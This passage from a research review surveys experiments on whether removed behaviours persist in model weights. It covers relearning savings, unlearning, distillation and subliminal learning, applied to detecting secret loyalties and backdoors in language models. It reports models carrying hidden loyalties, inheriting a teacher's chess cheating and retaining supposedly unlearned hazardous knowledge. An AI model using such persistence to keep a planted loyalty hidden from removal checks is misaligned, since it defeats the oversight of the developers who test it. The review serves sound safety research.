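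Luo and colleagues tested the prediction at three learning rates covering a tenfold range. The three curves for generation coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, and the three for representation coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. Neither set coincided when plotted against the other quantity. They also changed the loss to ignore any token to which the model already assigned a very low probability, which stopped training from suppressing the deleted rules any further. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

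Two common training settings changed the slow process without affecting the fast one. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, made the representations disappear sooner when it was strong enough. A pull towards the weights from before fine-tuning delayed their disappearance, and a strong pull prevented it for the whole run. So two developers could remove the same behaviour with the same data and see the same clean outputs, but have models that retain very different amounts of the underlying representations.

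### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues also tested relearning. They took the model at many points during fine-tuning, retrained it on the full language, and counted the steps until the share of deleted rules at each level returned to 45%, close to the original 50%. For comparison, they trained the same network on the full language from random weights.

| Level of the rule | Relearning after suppression, with representations intact | Relearning at the end of fine-tuning, with representations lost |
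|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | slower than from random weights | slower |
| 2 and 3 | faster | slower |
| 4 (root) | faster, by the largest factor | faster |

At three of the four levels, the model relearned the rules much faster than a new network learned them as long as the representations survived, which is what a tester would hope for. After very long fine-tuning, this advantage disappeared at every level except the root, so a relearning test run late enough can show no advantage where an earlier test would have shown a large one.

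Relearning was slower the longer the fine-tuning had lasted, but this slowdown began while the linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, so relearning speed did not depend only on the representations. Over the same period, the model assigned those rules lower and lower probabilities, which relearning had to reverse. If two formerly loyal models recover at different speeds, the slower one may only have had more removal training, with the same structure surviving in both.

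A new network learns the bottom-level rules within very few steps, because they only concern which tokens can stand next to each other. The fine-tuned model took longer even when it still represented the rules, because it first had to undo the suppression, so its savings were negative. Savings are most likely to mislead in this way for simple behaviours, possibly including plain praise of a principal, because a new network learns them quickly too.

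The root may be an example of the opposite error, in which a model relearns rules quickly even though they were removed. At the end of the longest fine-tuning, the model still relearned the root's deleted rules faster than a new network learned them, although probing showed that it had lost its representations of deleted rules at the lower levels. The relearning was probably faster because the model retained the other half of the language and did not have to relearn the whole hierarchy. But the probes did not cover the root, so something specific to its deleted rules may have survived.

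All of these relearning results come from a single run. A loyalty test also needs a fairer comparison than a network with random weights, which has not learned the kept rules or gone through the fine-tuning.

### A model that stopped writing French

The experiment with real text has a better control. Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on web documents in which each sentence was randomly in either English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps. To test whether it could still process French, they compared its internal states for French sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. After about 100 steps, the two sets of states became increasingly alike, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to detect what made the sentences coherent.

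They then trained the model on both languages again, starting from several points in the English-only fine-tuning. When they started from step 100, by which point the model had already stopped writing French, its predictions of French text recovered almost immediately to their original level. When they started from step 1,000 or later, recovery took far longer, nearly as long as a model trained only on English took to learn French. This English-only model serves much the same purpose as the never-loyal control, and the comparison with it makes this experiment the clearest evidence here that very fast relearning can reveal a surviving structure. The English-only model also learned French faster than a network with random weights, so a tester who used random weights as the baseline would have mistaken some of the benefit of knowing English for retained knowledge of French.

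Training between suppression and loss was much shorter in absolute terms than in the artificial language. A hundred steps came to about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the original training. Fine-tuning on French alone gave the same pattern with the languages reversed. A separate English-Turkish model also stopped generating a language before it lost its representation of that language, which makes the result less likely to depend on how similar English and French are. However, Luo and colleagues did only one fine-tuning run in each direction.

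The evidence from larger models is more limited. The researchers fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, on Python files rewritten to use either four-space indentation throughout or a single way of inserting values into text. They found a similar separation in only some cases, and they did not test relearning. The larger model is the same size as the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, so it remains uncertain whether a loyal model of that size would show two clearly separate stages.

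### Spurious forgetting

Other researchers have used the name "spurious forgetting" to study the period when a behaviour has stopped but the structure behind it remains. Zheng, Cai and colleagues introduced the term in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the final training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

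To test whether the model still had the old facts, the researchers fine-tuned it on questions about half of the original material and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% at the end of the training on new people. This design deals with the main weakness of a relearning test, which is that the retraining may itself teach the model the answers. It cannot have done so here, because one invented person's birthday contains no information about another's.

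The idea applies only partly to loyalty tests. If the relearning examples favour a politician on taxes, the model may generalize to favouring the same politician on schools, even if it was never loyal. The held-out material would have to be something the examples do not imply, such as an odd habit that the original loyalty training instilled.

Forgetting of this kind can reverse. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. The possible answers for one group, such as the cities they came from, did not overlap with those for the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group's facts fell to 12%, then largely recovered as the fine-tuning continued, although the fine-tuning data contained none of those facts. Recall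 later declined again, slowly and permanently.

The collapse happened because the new facts had something in common, so learning them moved the model's internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Even at the lowest point, for 86% of the first group's facts, the correct answer still ranked first among that group's answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared movement from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute the slow decline to learning the new facts also moving each old fact a little in its own direction, which lasts for as long as the model makes mistakes on the new facts. In Luo and colleagues' models, by contrast, noise kept eroding representations long after the behaviour had adapted.

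Palit and colleagues also found a way to bring back hidden facts without relearning. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on new facts until it lost many that it had known. They then removed the single strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix, and most of the lost facts returned. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, ordinary training never brought the old facts back, but this edit did. An owner who has a loyal model's weights from before and after removal could try the same edit and see whether the loyalty reappears. The edit adds no examples of loyal behaviour, so it would avoid the objection that it had taught the loyalty afresh. So far, the edit has worked only for facts, in one pretrained model.

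These experiments also show that recall can return during training on material unrelated to what was lost, so a loyalty that reappears on a relearning set might have reappeared on any fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on neutral text would show whether the loyalty returns there too.

### Savings grow with repeated retraining

How fast a model relearns a task also depends on how often it has relearned it before. Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, trained an image-recognition network on ten tasks in sequence, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a picture contains a red object. Whenever they added a task, they trained the network on a mixture of the new task and all the earlier ones until it reached 95% accuracy on each. The training needed to bring an old task back to that level fell roughly as a power law in the number of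 times the network had trained on it. When they trained copies of the network on a new task alone, the copies lost accuracy on the first task more slowly the more often the network had practised that first task.

The one exception was that, after the second task was introduced, the first took more training to relearn than it had taken to learn. Most studies of forgetting use only two tasks, and an experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that relearning is slower than learning. The interference nearly vanished when the tasks alternated between colour, shape and texture.

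A loyalty may also become faster to relearn with repeated training. A developer who removes it, tests the model by relearning, then removes it and tests again is training the model on the loyalty in each test, which could speed up the next recovery. Every relearning test should therefore start from a fresh copy of the weights, and the tested copy should not go back into use. An attacker who reinforced the loyalty at several stages of training could have produced the same effect. One model may then show higher savings than another because it was trained on the loyalty more times, even if the removal was equally thorough in both. The analogy is loose, because Davidson and Mozer's network kept training on the old tasks alongside the new ones and was also getting better at processing images in general.

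### From disuse to deliberate removal

A loyalty would probably also stop showing in a model's behaviour before the structure supporting it is gone. Behaviour stops first because changing a model's outputs takes only a small, consistent change to the weights, and this does not depend on the behaviour being a grammar rule or a language. A developer who ends removal training as soon as tests no longer detect the loyalty is therefore likely to leave some of the supporting structure in place.

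The slow rate is much less certain to carry over to loyalty removal. The grammar and bilingual models forgot because their training data left something out. Removal training targets the loyalty itself, so the steady part of the gradient might also weaken the underlying structure. If it does, loss of the structure could follow the faster $1/\eta$ rule.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied targeted suppression in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one feature while still reporting the rest. They then scored how well its output separated inputs with the feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When training could change only the output half of the network, the score fell to 0.504, but resetting a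 single number in that half brought it back to 0.820. When training could also change the compressing half, the same reset gave a score of 0.501, and a linear probe could barely detect the feature, though more flexible probes still found traces of it. Targeted training can therefore hide a feature or largely destroy it, depending on which weights it can change.

Samanta and colleagues also found that training on the other features alone could weaken the unwanted one, even with no pressure on its own output. That conflicts with a simple reading of the noise hypothesis, in which nothing steady acts on an unused representation. The conflict probably arises because 16 features share only four numbers in this model, so an unused feature interferes with the others and training tends to shrink it. Large models have more room, but nobody knows how much a loyalty would interfere with everything else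 they do.

One of their failed repairs changed the network's output so that it gave a strong signal for the hidden feature, but the signal was even stronger when the feature was absent. A relearning test for loyalty could run into the same problem, which Lamerton and Roger's principal selectivity guards against.

Another difference is that the model that stopped writing French kept its knowledge of the language for a while, whereas a loyalty is mainly a tendency to act on knowledge that any model has. A loyalty is therefore more like what Zheng and colleagues call task alignment, a model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. They found that the first 150 training steps on new material largely undid the old task alignment, while the knowledge survived.

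In another of their experiments, a chat model initially refused every harmful request in a standard test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals then raised its refusal rate to about 99%. They attribute this to surviving knowledge, but the same ten examples might also teach a model with no safety training to refuse. If a loyalty behaves like those refusals, it could come back after ten examples even though removal had undone it.

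## Experiments that match training histories

Giving the same ten examples to a matched model that never learned to refuse would show whether the examples revive old training or teach refusal from scratch. Several studies have made similar comparisons with facts, languages and arithmetic to measure how much of a head start earlier learning gives. One of them found a way to remove most of that head start.

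### Invented facts with three histories

Zhou's experiment on partly forgotten facts makes the most carefully matched comparison. It used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is the same size as the smallest of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models. Zhou made up 576 facts about an invented world, such as that Myrorak's element is zoridium. Each fact linked a name to one of eight possible answers. Zhou discarded any fact for which the model already ranked the chosen answer first before training on the facts.

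Each fact then had one of three training histories:

- **Learned:** the training text states that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- **Control:** the text gives Myrorak a registry code and says that zoridium is the element of something else. The model sees both names equally often but never learns that they belong together.
- **Wrong:** the text states that Myrorak's element is queltrium, which is another of the eight possible answers.

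Because some facts are easier to learn than others, Zhou trained several copies of the model and rotated the facts among the training histories, so that every comparison was between the same facts under different histories. The copies in a group stopped training at the same point, once all of them had passed their checks, so that none had more practice than the others.

Next, all the copies learned roughly 3,000 unrelated facts, with no reminders of the old ones. Zhou then retrained them on the correct version of each old fact separately, starting from the same saved weights each time. Each update used two sentences stating the fact, and the test questions used different wording. The main results come from 192 facts that Zhou had set aside for this purpose.

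To measure how strongly a model favours the right answer, Zhou takes the probability $p$ that it assigns to that answer, counting only the eight possible ones, and converts it to log-odds:

$$L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that guesses evenly among eight answers has $p = 1/8$ and log-odds of $L \approx -1.95$ nats. The log-odds are 0 at $p = 0.5$ and about 2.2 nats at $p = 0.9$.

A model that starts ahead could look like a faster learner just because it finishes ahead, so Zhou subtracts each history's own starting level. The gain after $u$ updates is $L(u) - L(0)$. Zhou averages the gain over $u = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and $16$, writes the average as $\bar g$, and subtracts one history's average from the other's:

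$$S = \bar g_{\text{Learned}} - \bar g_{\text{Control}}$$

If $S$ is positive, the model regained the fact faster than it learned a matched fact it had never been taught. The window ends at 16 updates because by then the difference between the two histories has nearly disappeared.

After 100 steps of training on unrelated facts, $S$ was 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats in three training runs, an average of 0.177. The 95% interval was above zero in each run. The early retraining raised the odds of the right answer about 1.19 times as much for Learned facts as for Control facts, which is a modest head start.

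Zhou added the Wrong history in a second version of the experiment to check whether practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element was enough to speed up learning. It apparently was not, since the average difference between Wrong and Control was −0.002 nats and none of the three runs showed a clear advantage for Wrong. In this version, Learned beat Control by 0.170 nats, close to the original result, although the interval excluded zero in only two of the three runs. The Wrong result is ambiguous because having learned "queltrium" might make the question more familiar but also interfere with learning the new answer, and the two effects could cancel out.

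### Partial forgetting

The model had only partly forgotten the Learned facts when relearning began. It still favoured the right answer by 0.38 to 0.43 nats more than it did for Control facts, so its odds of answering correctly were about one and a half times as high. Zhou could not make it forget more without breaking it. A harsher procedure, which overwrote the facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate, reduced the gap to about 0.09 nats, but only because the model had stopped working and was guessing on everything.

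Subtracting the starting level does not fully solve this problem, because a model that starts higher may have less room to improve. Before the unrelated training, when the model still knew the Learned facts, $S$ was −4.89. The model had almost nothing left to gain on those facts but still had to learn the Control facts. A tester who used the same measure on a loyalty that removal had barely weakened would wrongly conclude that the model was slow to relearn it.

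Zhou therefore checked the result in two ways. First, Zhou fitted a line relating each fact's savings to how much the model still favoured its answer, and used it to estimate the savings when that preference was zero. Second, Zhou compared Learned and Control facts with similar starting levels. Savings stayed positive in all three runs with both methods, and the second gave 0.22 to 0.26 nats, more than the uncorrected figure. Both methods become unreliable if too few facts in the two histories start at similar levels, so Zhou claims only that the remaining preference, as far as the test could measure it, does not explain the savings.

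The size of the savings in relearning also did not track how much the model seemed to have forgotten. Between 50 and 250 steps of unrelated training, the model's remaining preference for the Learned facts shrank and then partly recovered, but savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats.

Zhou measured the head start as training saved by counting the updates needed to bring the right answer to a probability of 90%. Learned facts needed about 0.69 fewer updates than Control facts. A separate set of 192 facts that the model had never seen took 3.7 to 4.0 updates, so the saving was about 18% of the updates needed for first learning. This percentage is less certain than the result in nats, because it compares different facts and because the interval in one of the three runs included zero.

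For a tester, the most important number here may be the four updates needed to learn a completely new fact, because a forgotten fact that returned after three would have been only one update faster.

Zhou tried to show that models with the two histories behaved alike before relearning, and planned to count them as equivalent if a standard measure of the distance between their outputs fell below 0.03. But two models with the same history, trained with different random seeds, were 0.040 apart, so even they would have failed. Before claiming that a formerly loyal model behaves like a never-loyal one, a tester needs to know how much two never-loyal models differ.

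Zhou's design can be adapted to loyalty by treating the thing learned as whose interests to serve in a certain kind of conversation. A Learned model would be trained to serve politician A. A Wrong model, the other-principal control, would be trained to serve politician B in the same conversations. A Control model, the never-loyal control, would read just as much about A and practise the same kinds of conversation without taking anyone's side. All three would go through the same removal and then be trained to serve A. As before, if the Learned model learned faster than both of the others, that would suggest that something tied to A remained. If the Wrong and Control models learned equally fast, the Wrong model might still have a general readiness to serve somebody, hidden by a leftover attachment to B.

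### A lost first language

People born in Korea and adopted as children in Sweden or the Netherlands can relearn Korean sound contrasts unusually fast as adults, even if they don't consciously remember the language. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in speech-recognition models, using about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of English, French and German. In one of their main comparisons, they trained a model on German until its word error rate fell to about 14%, then trained it only on French.

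This model lost its German almost completely. After 4,000 updates on French, it predicted the next piece of a German word correctly 25.9% of the time. It would have scored 25.4% with scrambled input instead of the recording, so it was using almost nothing from the sound. The experiment therefore avoids much of the difficulty that Zhou had with partial forgetting.

After the French training, the researchers taught the model German again and counted the steps it needed to reach 70% accuracy. It needed 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French (95% interval 12.3 to 16.2%). To check whether any first language would have helped, the researchers also trained models that had learned English before French. The formerly German model needed 12.8% fewer steps than these (95% interval 10.9 to 14.8%). The two figures imply that starting with English reduced the steps by less than 2%,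 so nearly all of the reduction came from the earlier German training.

The models that started with English serve the same purpose as the other-principal control. English makes the comparison stricter because it is closely related to German. With an unrelated language, the researchers could not have told whether the model had kept German or only some sounds common to Germanic languages. For the same reason, a tester might choose a comparison politician whose views are similar to the former principal's.

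Plantinga and colleagues also looked inside the models, comparing which German recordings each one represented as similar. In the early layers, the models that started with German still resembled German-trained models more than French-only models did, by 8.3% on the study's scale. The figure for the models that started with English was 6.3%, and the two intervals overlapped, so this measure, unlike relearning speed, could not separate a trace of German from a trace of Germanic languages in general.

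The researchers then looked for the part of the model that was responsible. The part that processes sound has 12 successive layers. They exchanged groups of these layers between the formerly German models and the French-only models, then briefly trained the edges of the transplanted groups on French so that the layers would fit together. Finally, they taught all the models German. The difference in learning speed was smallest when they exchanged the earliest layers, which process sound before the model can tell speech sounds apart. According to the study's abstract, the advantage disappeared after this exchange, but the detailed results support only a large reduction.

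This is better evidence about a surviving structure than a relearning curve alone, because the head start depended on having particular layers. A tester could do the same with a formerly loyal model and a never-loyal control. If the head start again depended on a group of layers, something in those layers was helping the model relearn the loyalty. The tester would still have to show that those layers helped specifically with loyalty to the former principal.

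The location of the savings gives less reason to expect a removed loyalty to leave similar traces. Plantinga and colleagues think that early layers resist change because all the later ones depend on them, whereas training can overwrite high-level representations with little disruption. A loyalty presumably depends on high-level concepts, and a model usually acquires it after learning the basics of language. If their explanation also holds for language models, a removed loyalty may leave less behind than a lost first language does. Training the loyalty for longer might not strengthen the trace. In the speech models, the trace was strongest when training on the first language had lasted about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, and it slowly weakened with more.

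### Imitating a model that never knew

A developer might try to erase a loyalty by training the model until its outputs match those of a model that was never loyal. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* on two abilities, Korean and multiplication and division. For Korean, they trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They call the second model the oracle because it shows how the first would behave if it had never seen Korean. For arithmetic, they trained a model on all four operations and its oracle on only addition and subtraction.

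They then trained each full model to match its oracle's next-word probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material, until the difference was close to zero. The model that had once predicted Korean well now did so as badly as one that had never learned it. Judged by its outputs, this removal was nearly perfect, and far more thorough than a developer could manage in practice, since developers rarely have an oracle to copy.

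But when Lee and colleagues trained the models on Korean again, the model that had known it before improved much faster than the oracle. The same happened with multiplication and division. They tried ten learning rates, from very low to very high, and the formerly capable model was faster at every one.

They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did, so imitation training had not made models easier to teach in general. The fast relearning must have come from something in the full model's weights before the imitation began.

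This is the clearest demonstration that two models can behave the same and still relearn at very different speeds because of their earlier training. It also addresses an objection to Zhou's result, because very little of the old behaviour was left when relearning started. The comparison with loyalty is limited, though, because Korean made up half of all the text the model had been trained on, while a loyalty is a small addition to a model already trained on a great deal of other material. A loyalty may therefore leave much less in the weights that could survive removal.

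### Distillation into new weights

The model that started from random weights also suggests a method of removal. If the old weights retain traces of the loyalty, a developer can train a new network to copy the model's behaviour without reusing those weights. Lee and colleagues used one of three standard unlearning methods to suppress a model's Korean, or its multiplication and division, and then distilled that model into a new network with random weights.

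The models that had only undergone unlearning regained the lost ability quickly. The distilled models took much longer, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Distillation worked least well in arithmetic when the teacher had been unlearned with a method that scrambles its internal states. That teacher had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still scored 6.8% on the operations it was supposed to lose. With a better method, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. A distilled model learns from its teacher's outputs, so it also copies any damage or leftover ability that shows in them.

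Training a network from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. The copy is undamaged at $\alpha = 0$ and keeps none of the old weights at $\alpha = 1$. The researchers then repaired the copy by training it to imitate the suppressed model, usually until it regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks.

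Replacing more of the old weights made the model slower to relearn, but the repair also took more training. Replacing a fifth of the weights noticeably slowed relearning in Korean, while arithmetic showed a benefit only when more than half were replaced. At the strongest settings, the repaired models resisted relearning as well as a model trained on filtered data and required 60 to 80% as much compute.

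These results help justify the relearning test. Lee and colleagues controlled how much of the old model was left, and relearning speed changed accordingly. However, the damage affected the whole network, so the experiment does not show which parts made relearning fast.

Results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. Damage and repair made the knowledge harder to bring back, but the model scored about 4.9% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The company that built a model could afford more repair training, but a new owner who wants to remove a loyalty might have neither the pretraining data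 nor the budget.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation might also pass on a loyalty, as the earlier owl experiments suggest. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who published those experiments, call the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, using cats as their example. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

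More complicated behaviours can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on number sequences from these teachers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and on none of the other prompts. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

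Dubiński and colleagues mention secret loyalties as one reason to study this, but did not test one. Their setup also made transfer easier. In the main French experiment, they kept only the half of the number sequences most typical of the teacher and trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. When students trained on the numbers alone, the French behaviour needed 50 times as much data, peaked at 17% and fell to 8.5% by the end.

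Several later results support the conclusion by Cloud and colleagues that teacher and student must share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues transferred improved letter counting from one copy of a model to another, but not to a model from another developer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for three animals did not pass between two different models in either direction.

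This is expected in theory because, if student and teacher started from the same weights, a gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that the student can recover a preference from a slight change in the numbers only if its internal structure links the two in the same way as the teacher's.

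A shared starting point helps a student model pick up its teacher's preference but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number sequences. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control student, typically by less than one point.

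In a second set-up, where the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model. Lee and colleagues' distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities, so random starting weights might not be enough to keep a loyalty out. Tang and colleagues sharply reduced the transfer by leaving animal names out of the training loss. A developer could do the same with the former principal's name, but a loyalty can also show in an argument that never mentions the principal.

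Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights and leaves the originals fixed. In their experiments, it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that it depended heavily on context. In one case, a student model named the wolf in about 50% of answers when given the opening instruction used in training, but in only about 13% without any instruction, not far above the original model's 9%. A tester who checked a distilled model with only one instruction could easily miss an inherited trait.

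Even when a student shows the teacher's behaviour, it may have learned that behaviour from the training data rather than from the teacher. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distils backdoored models on data that contains the trigger, and uses reference students to separate the teacher's contribution from that of the data. With Llama and Gemma models, the reference students learned one type of backdoor almost as well as the distilled students did, so the teacher had added little. With Qwen, the teacher was essential. Distilling a formerly loyal model on text full of praise for its principal would raise the same doubt about the source of any loyalty in the student.

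Researchers can also easily mistake an inherited interest in a subject for an inherited preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most studies use teachers that favour the subject being tested, so they cannot tell whether the student has learned to favour it or only to mention it more often. A student that keeps mentioning a politician is therefore not necessarily loyal to that politician. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the teacher's own. If loyalties transfer in the same way, a student distilled from a model loyal to one politician might favour that politician's ally, and a test that covered only the original politician would miss it.

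In the experiments on subliminal learning described here, the teacher still had its trait when it produced the training data. A developer who distils a model after removal uses a teacher that no longer shows the loyalty, and these experiments do not show whether a suppressed loyalty would pass to the student. A tester could find out by distilling a formerly loyal model and a never-loyal control into identical students, using the same text, and comparing how fast the two students learn the loyalty.

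## Unlearned knowledge and tests of tamper resistance

Most relearning tests on language models come from research on unlearning, in which developers try to remove specific knowledge from a finished model, such as how to make a weapon or somebody's home address. They do this when they cannot afford to train a new model without the offending text. Researchers have mostly tested for success by questioning the model about the removed subject, and counted the knowledge as gone if the model could no longer answer.

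Relearning tests showed that models can retain knowledge that unlearning appears to have removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to studies from 2023 and 2024 in which unlearned models rapidly regained knowledge after fine-tuning on small amounts of the original material. Łucki and colleagues recovered knowledge without fine-tuning, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). They cancelled certain directions in an unlearned model's internal states while it ran, leaving its weights unchanged. Its accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Since this involved no training, the knowledge must still have been in the model.

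Some researchers began to grade unlearning methods by how many fine-tuning steps a model needed to regain what it had lost. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected that this number has no reliable baseline and proposed a test that does not depend on speed.

### Testing on held-out facts

Deeb and Roger start from a definition. An unlearning method has removed the answer to a question if the weights it leaves behind would have been no different had the answer been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the usual random variation in training. With $\theta$ for the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after it and $Y$ for the answer, the condition is:

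$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another. Deeb and Roger estimate it by dividing the unlearned facts into five groups of 157, fine-tuning the model on four groups and testing it on the fifth. In one set, the facts are the years of major twentieth-century events. Knowing the year of one event does not help predict the year of another, so the 628 facts used for fine-tuning contain almost no information about the 157 in the test.

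Testing on held-out questions answers the objection that a relearning test may simply teach the model the answers. If the model gets these questions right, the answers must already have been in its weights. The fine-tuning can only have restored its tendency to answer questions of that kind, which unlearning had suppressed for all five groups together. Zheng and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they retrained a model on half of their invented people and tested it on the other half.

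To check that nothing leaked between the groups, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays, took a model that had never seen any of them, and fine-tuned it on four of the five groups. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options.

They then tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. One raises the loss on the unwanted facts while training normally on other text. Another, RMU, disturbs the model's internal states when it reads unwanted text, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather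 than removed.

The results differed for the random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. RMU still left a high recovery rate, but the other two methods brought it below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so those two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse.

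A loyalty normally comes from fine-tuning too, so results on pretrained knowledge probably overstate how much of a loyalty would survive removal. But the birthdays are only one set of facts, and a model can learn them with far less training than the 60,000 conversations Lamerton and Roger needed to train a loyalty. A loyalty trained on that many conversations may be harder to reverse.

A low recovery rate does not prove that the facts were erased, because a model might hide each fact separately, and retraining it on some might then not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some people's birthdays and keep others. The unwanted birthdays had to be intact, because the layers that held them had not changed. Unlearning had reduced accuracy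 on these birthdays to 35%, but retraining the model on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test therefore detected hidden knowledge in one hard case where the knowledge was known to remain, though a model might hide things in ways that nobody has tried.

Like Zheng and colleagues' test, this one applies only partly to dispositions. They do not divide into independent pieces, so retraining a model on some loyal behaviour partly teaches it the rest. Deeb and Roger note the same problem with abilities such as coding. A partial remedy, based on the birthday check, is to give a never-loyal control the same retraining and measure how much of the held-out behaviour it picks up. Only the additional held-out behaviour in the formerly loyal model could come from its earlier loyalty. Researchers have begun to run relearning tests on unlearned dispositions, for example on deception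 in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026).

### Relearning from harmless data

Knowledge can also return when the relearning set contains none of it. In one experiment that Yoon and colleagues describe, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. The usual explanation was that the descriptions were about the same topic. The BLUR benchmark supported this explanation, because the model recovered more when the relearning data was more relevant. BLUR sorted the data into three levels of relevance, which for Harry Potter were text about Potter, text about wizards in general, and meaningless filler in mock Latin.

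Yoon and colleagues found two problems with this comparison. The three sets differed in size, so one pass through each gave the models different numbers of gradient steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, but BLUR measured it only at the end. When they allowed every set the same number of steps and used the highest recovery reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant data disappeared. On the Harry Potter material, the mock Latin worked about as well as the text about Potter.

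The researchers then separated the effect of topic from that of wording. They took a model trained on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and had it unlearn ten of those authors. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the author's full name. One relearning set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for full names in the same words as the target questions, but about authors the model had not been made to unlearn. The second set was about twice as similar to the target questions (0.45 against 0.23, where 1 means identical), based on how many characters must change to turn one sentence into another.

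With all three unlearning methods, fine-tuning on the second set brought back more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on the first. One of the methods raises the loss on the unwanted text. After 50 steps of it, the first set recovered nothing, however long the fine-tuning lasted, while the second set brought names back within a few steps. This is surprising because the questions in the first set contained the forgotten names, while the second set never mentioned them.

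The names seem to have come back because unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording of the answers. Every target answer began in almost the same way ("The full name of the author is"), and as unlearning went on, the loss on these words grew faster than the loss on the names. Training on other authors restored the wording, which brought the names back too. Yoon and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rephrase the target questions in many ways before unlearning. The two losses then stayed balanced, and after 50 unlearning steps no names came back.

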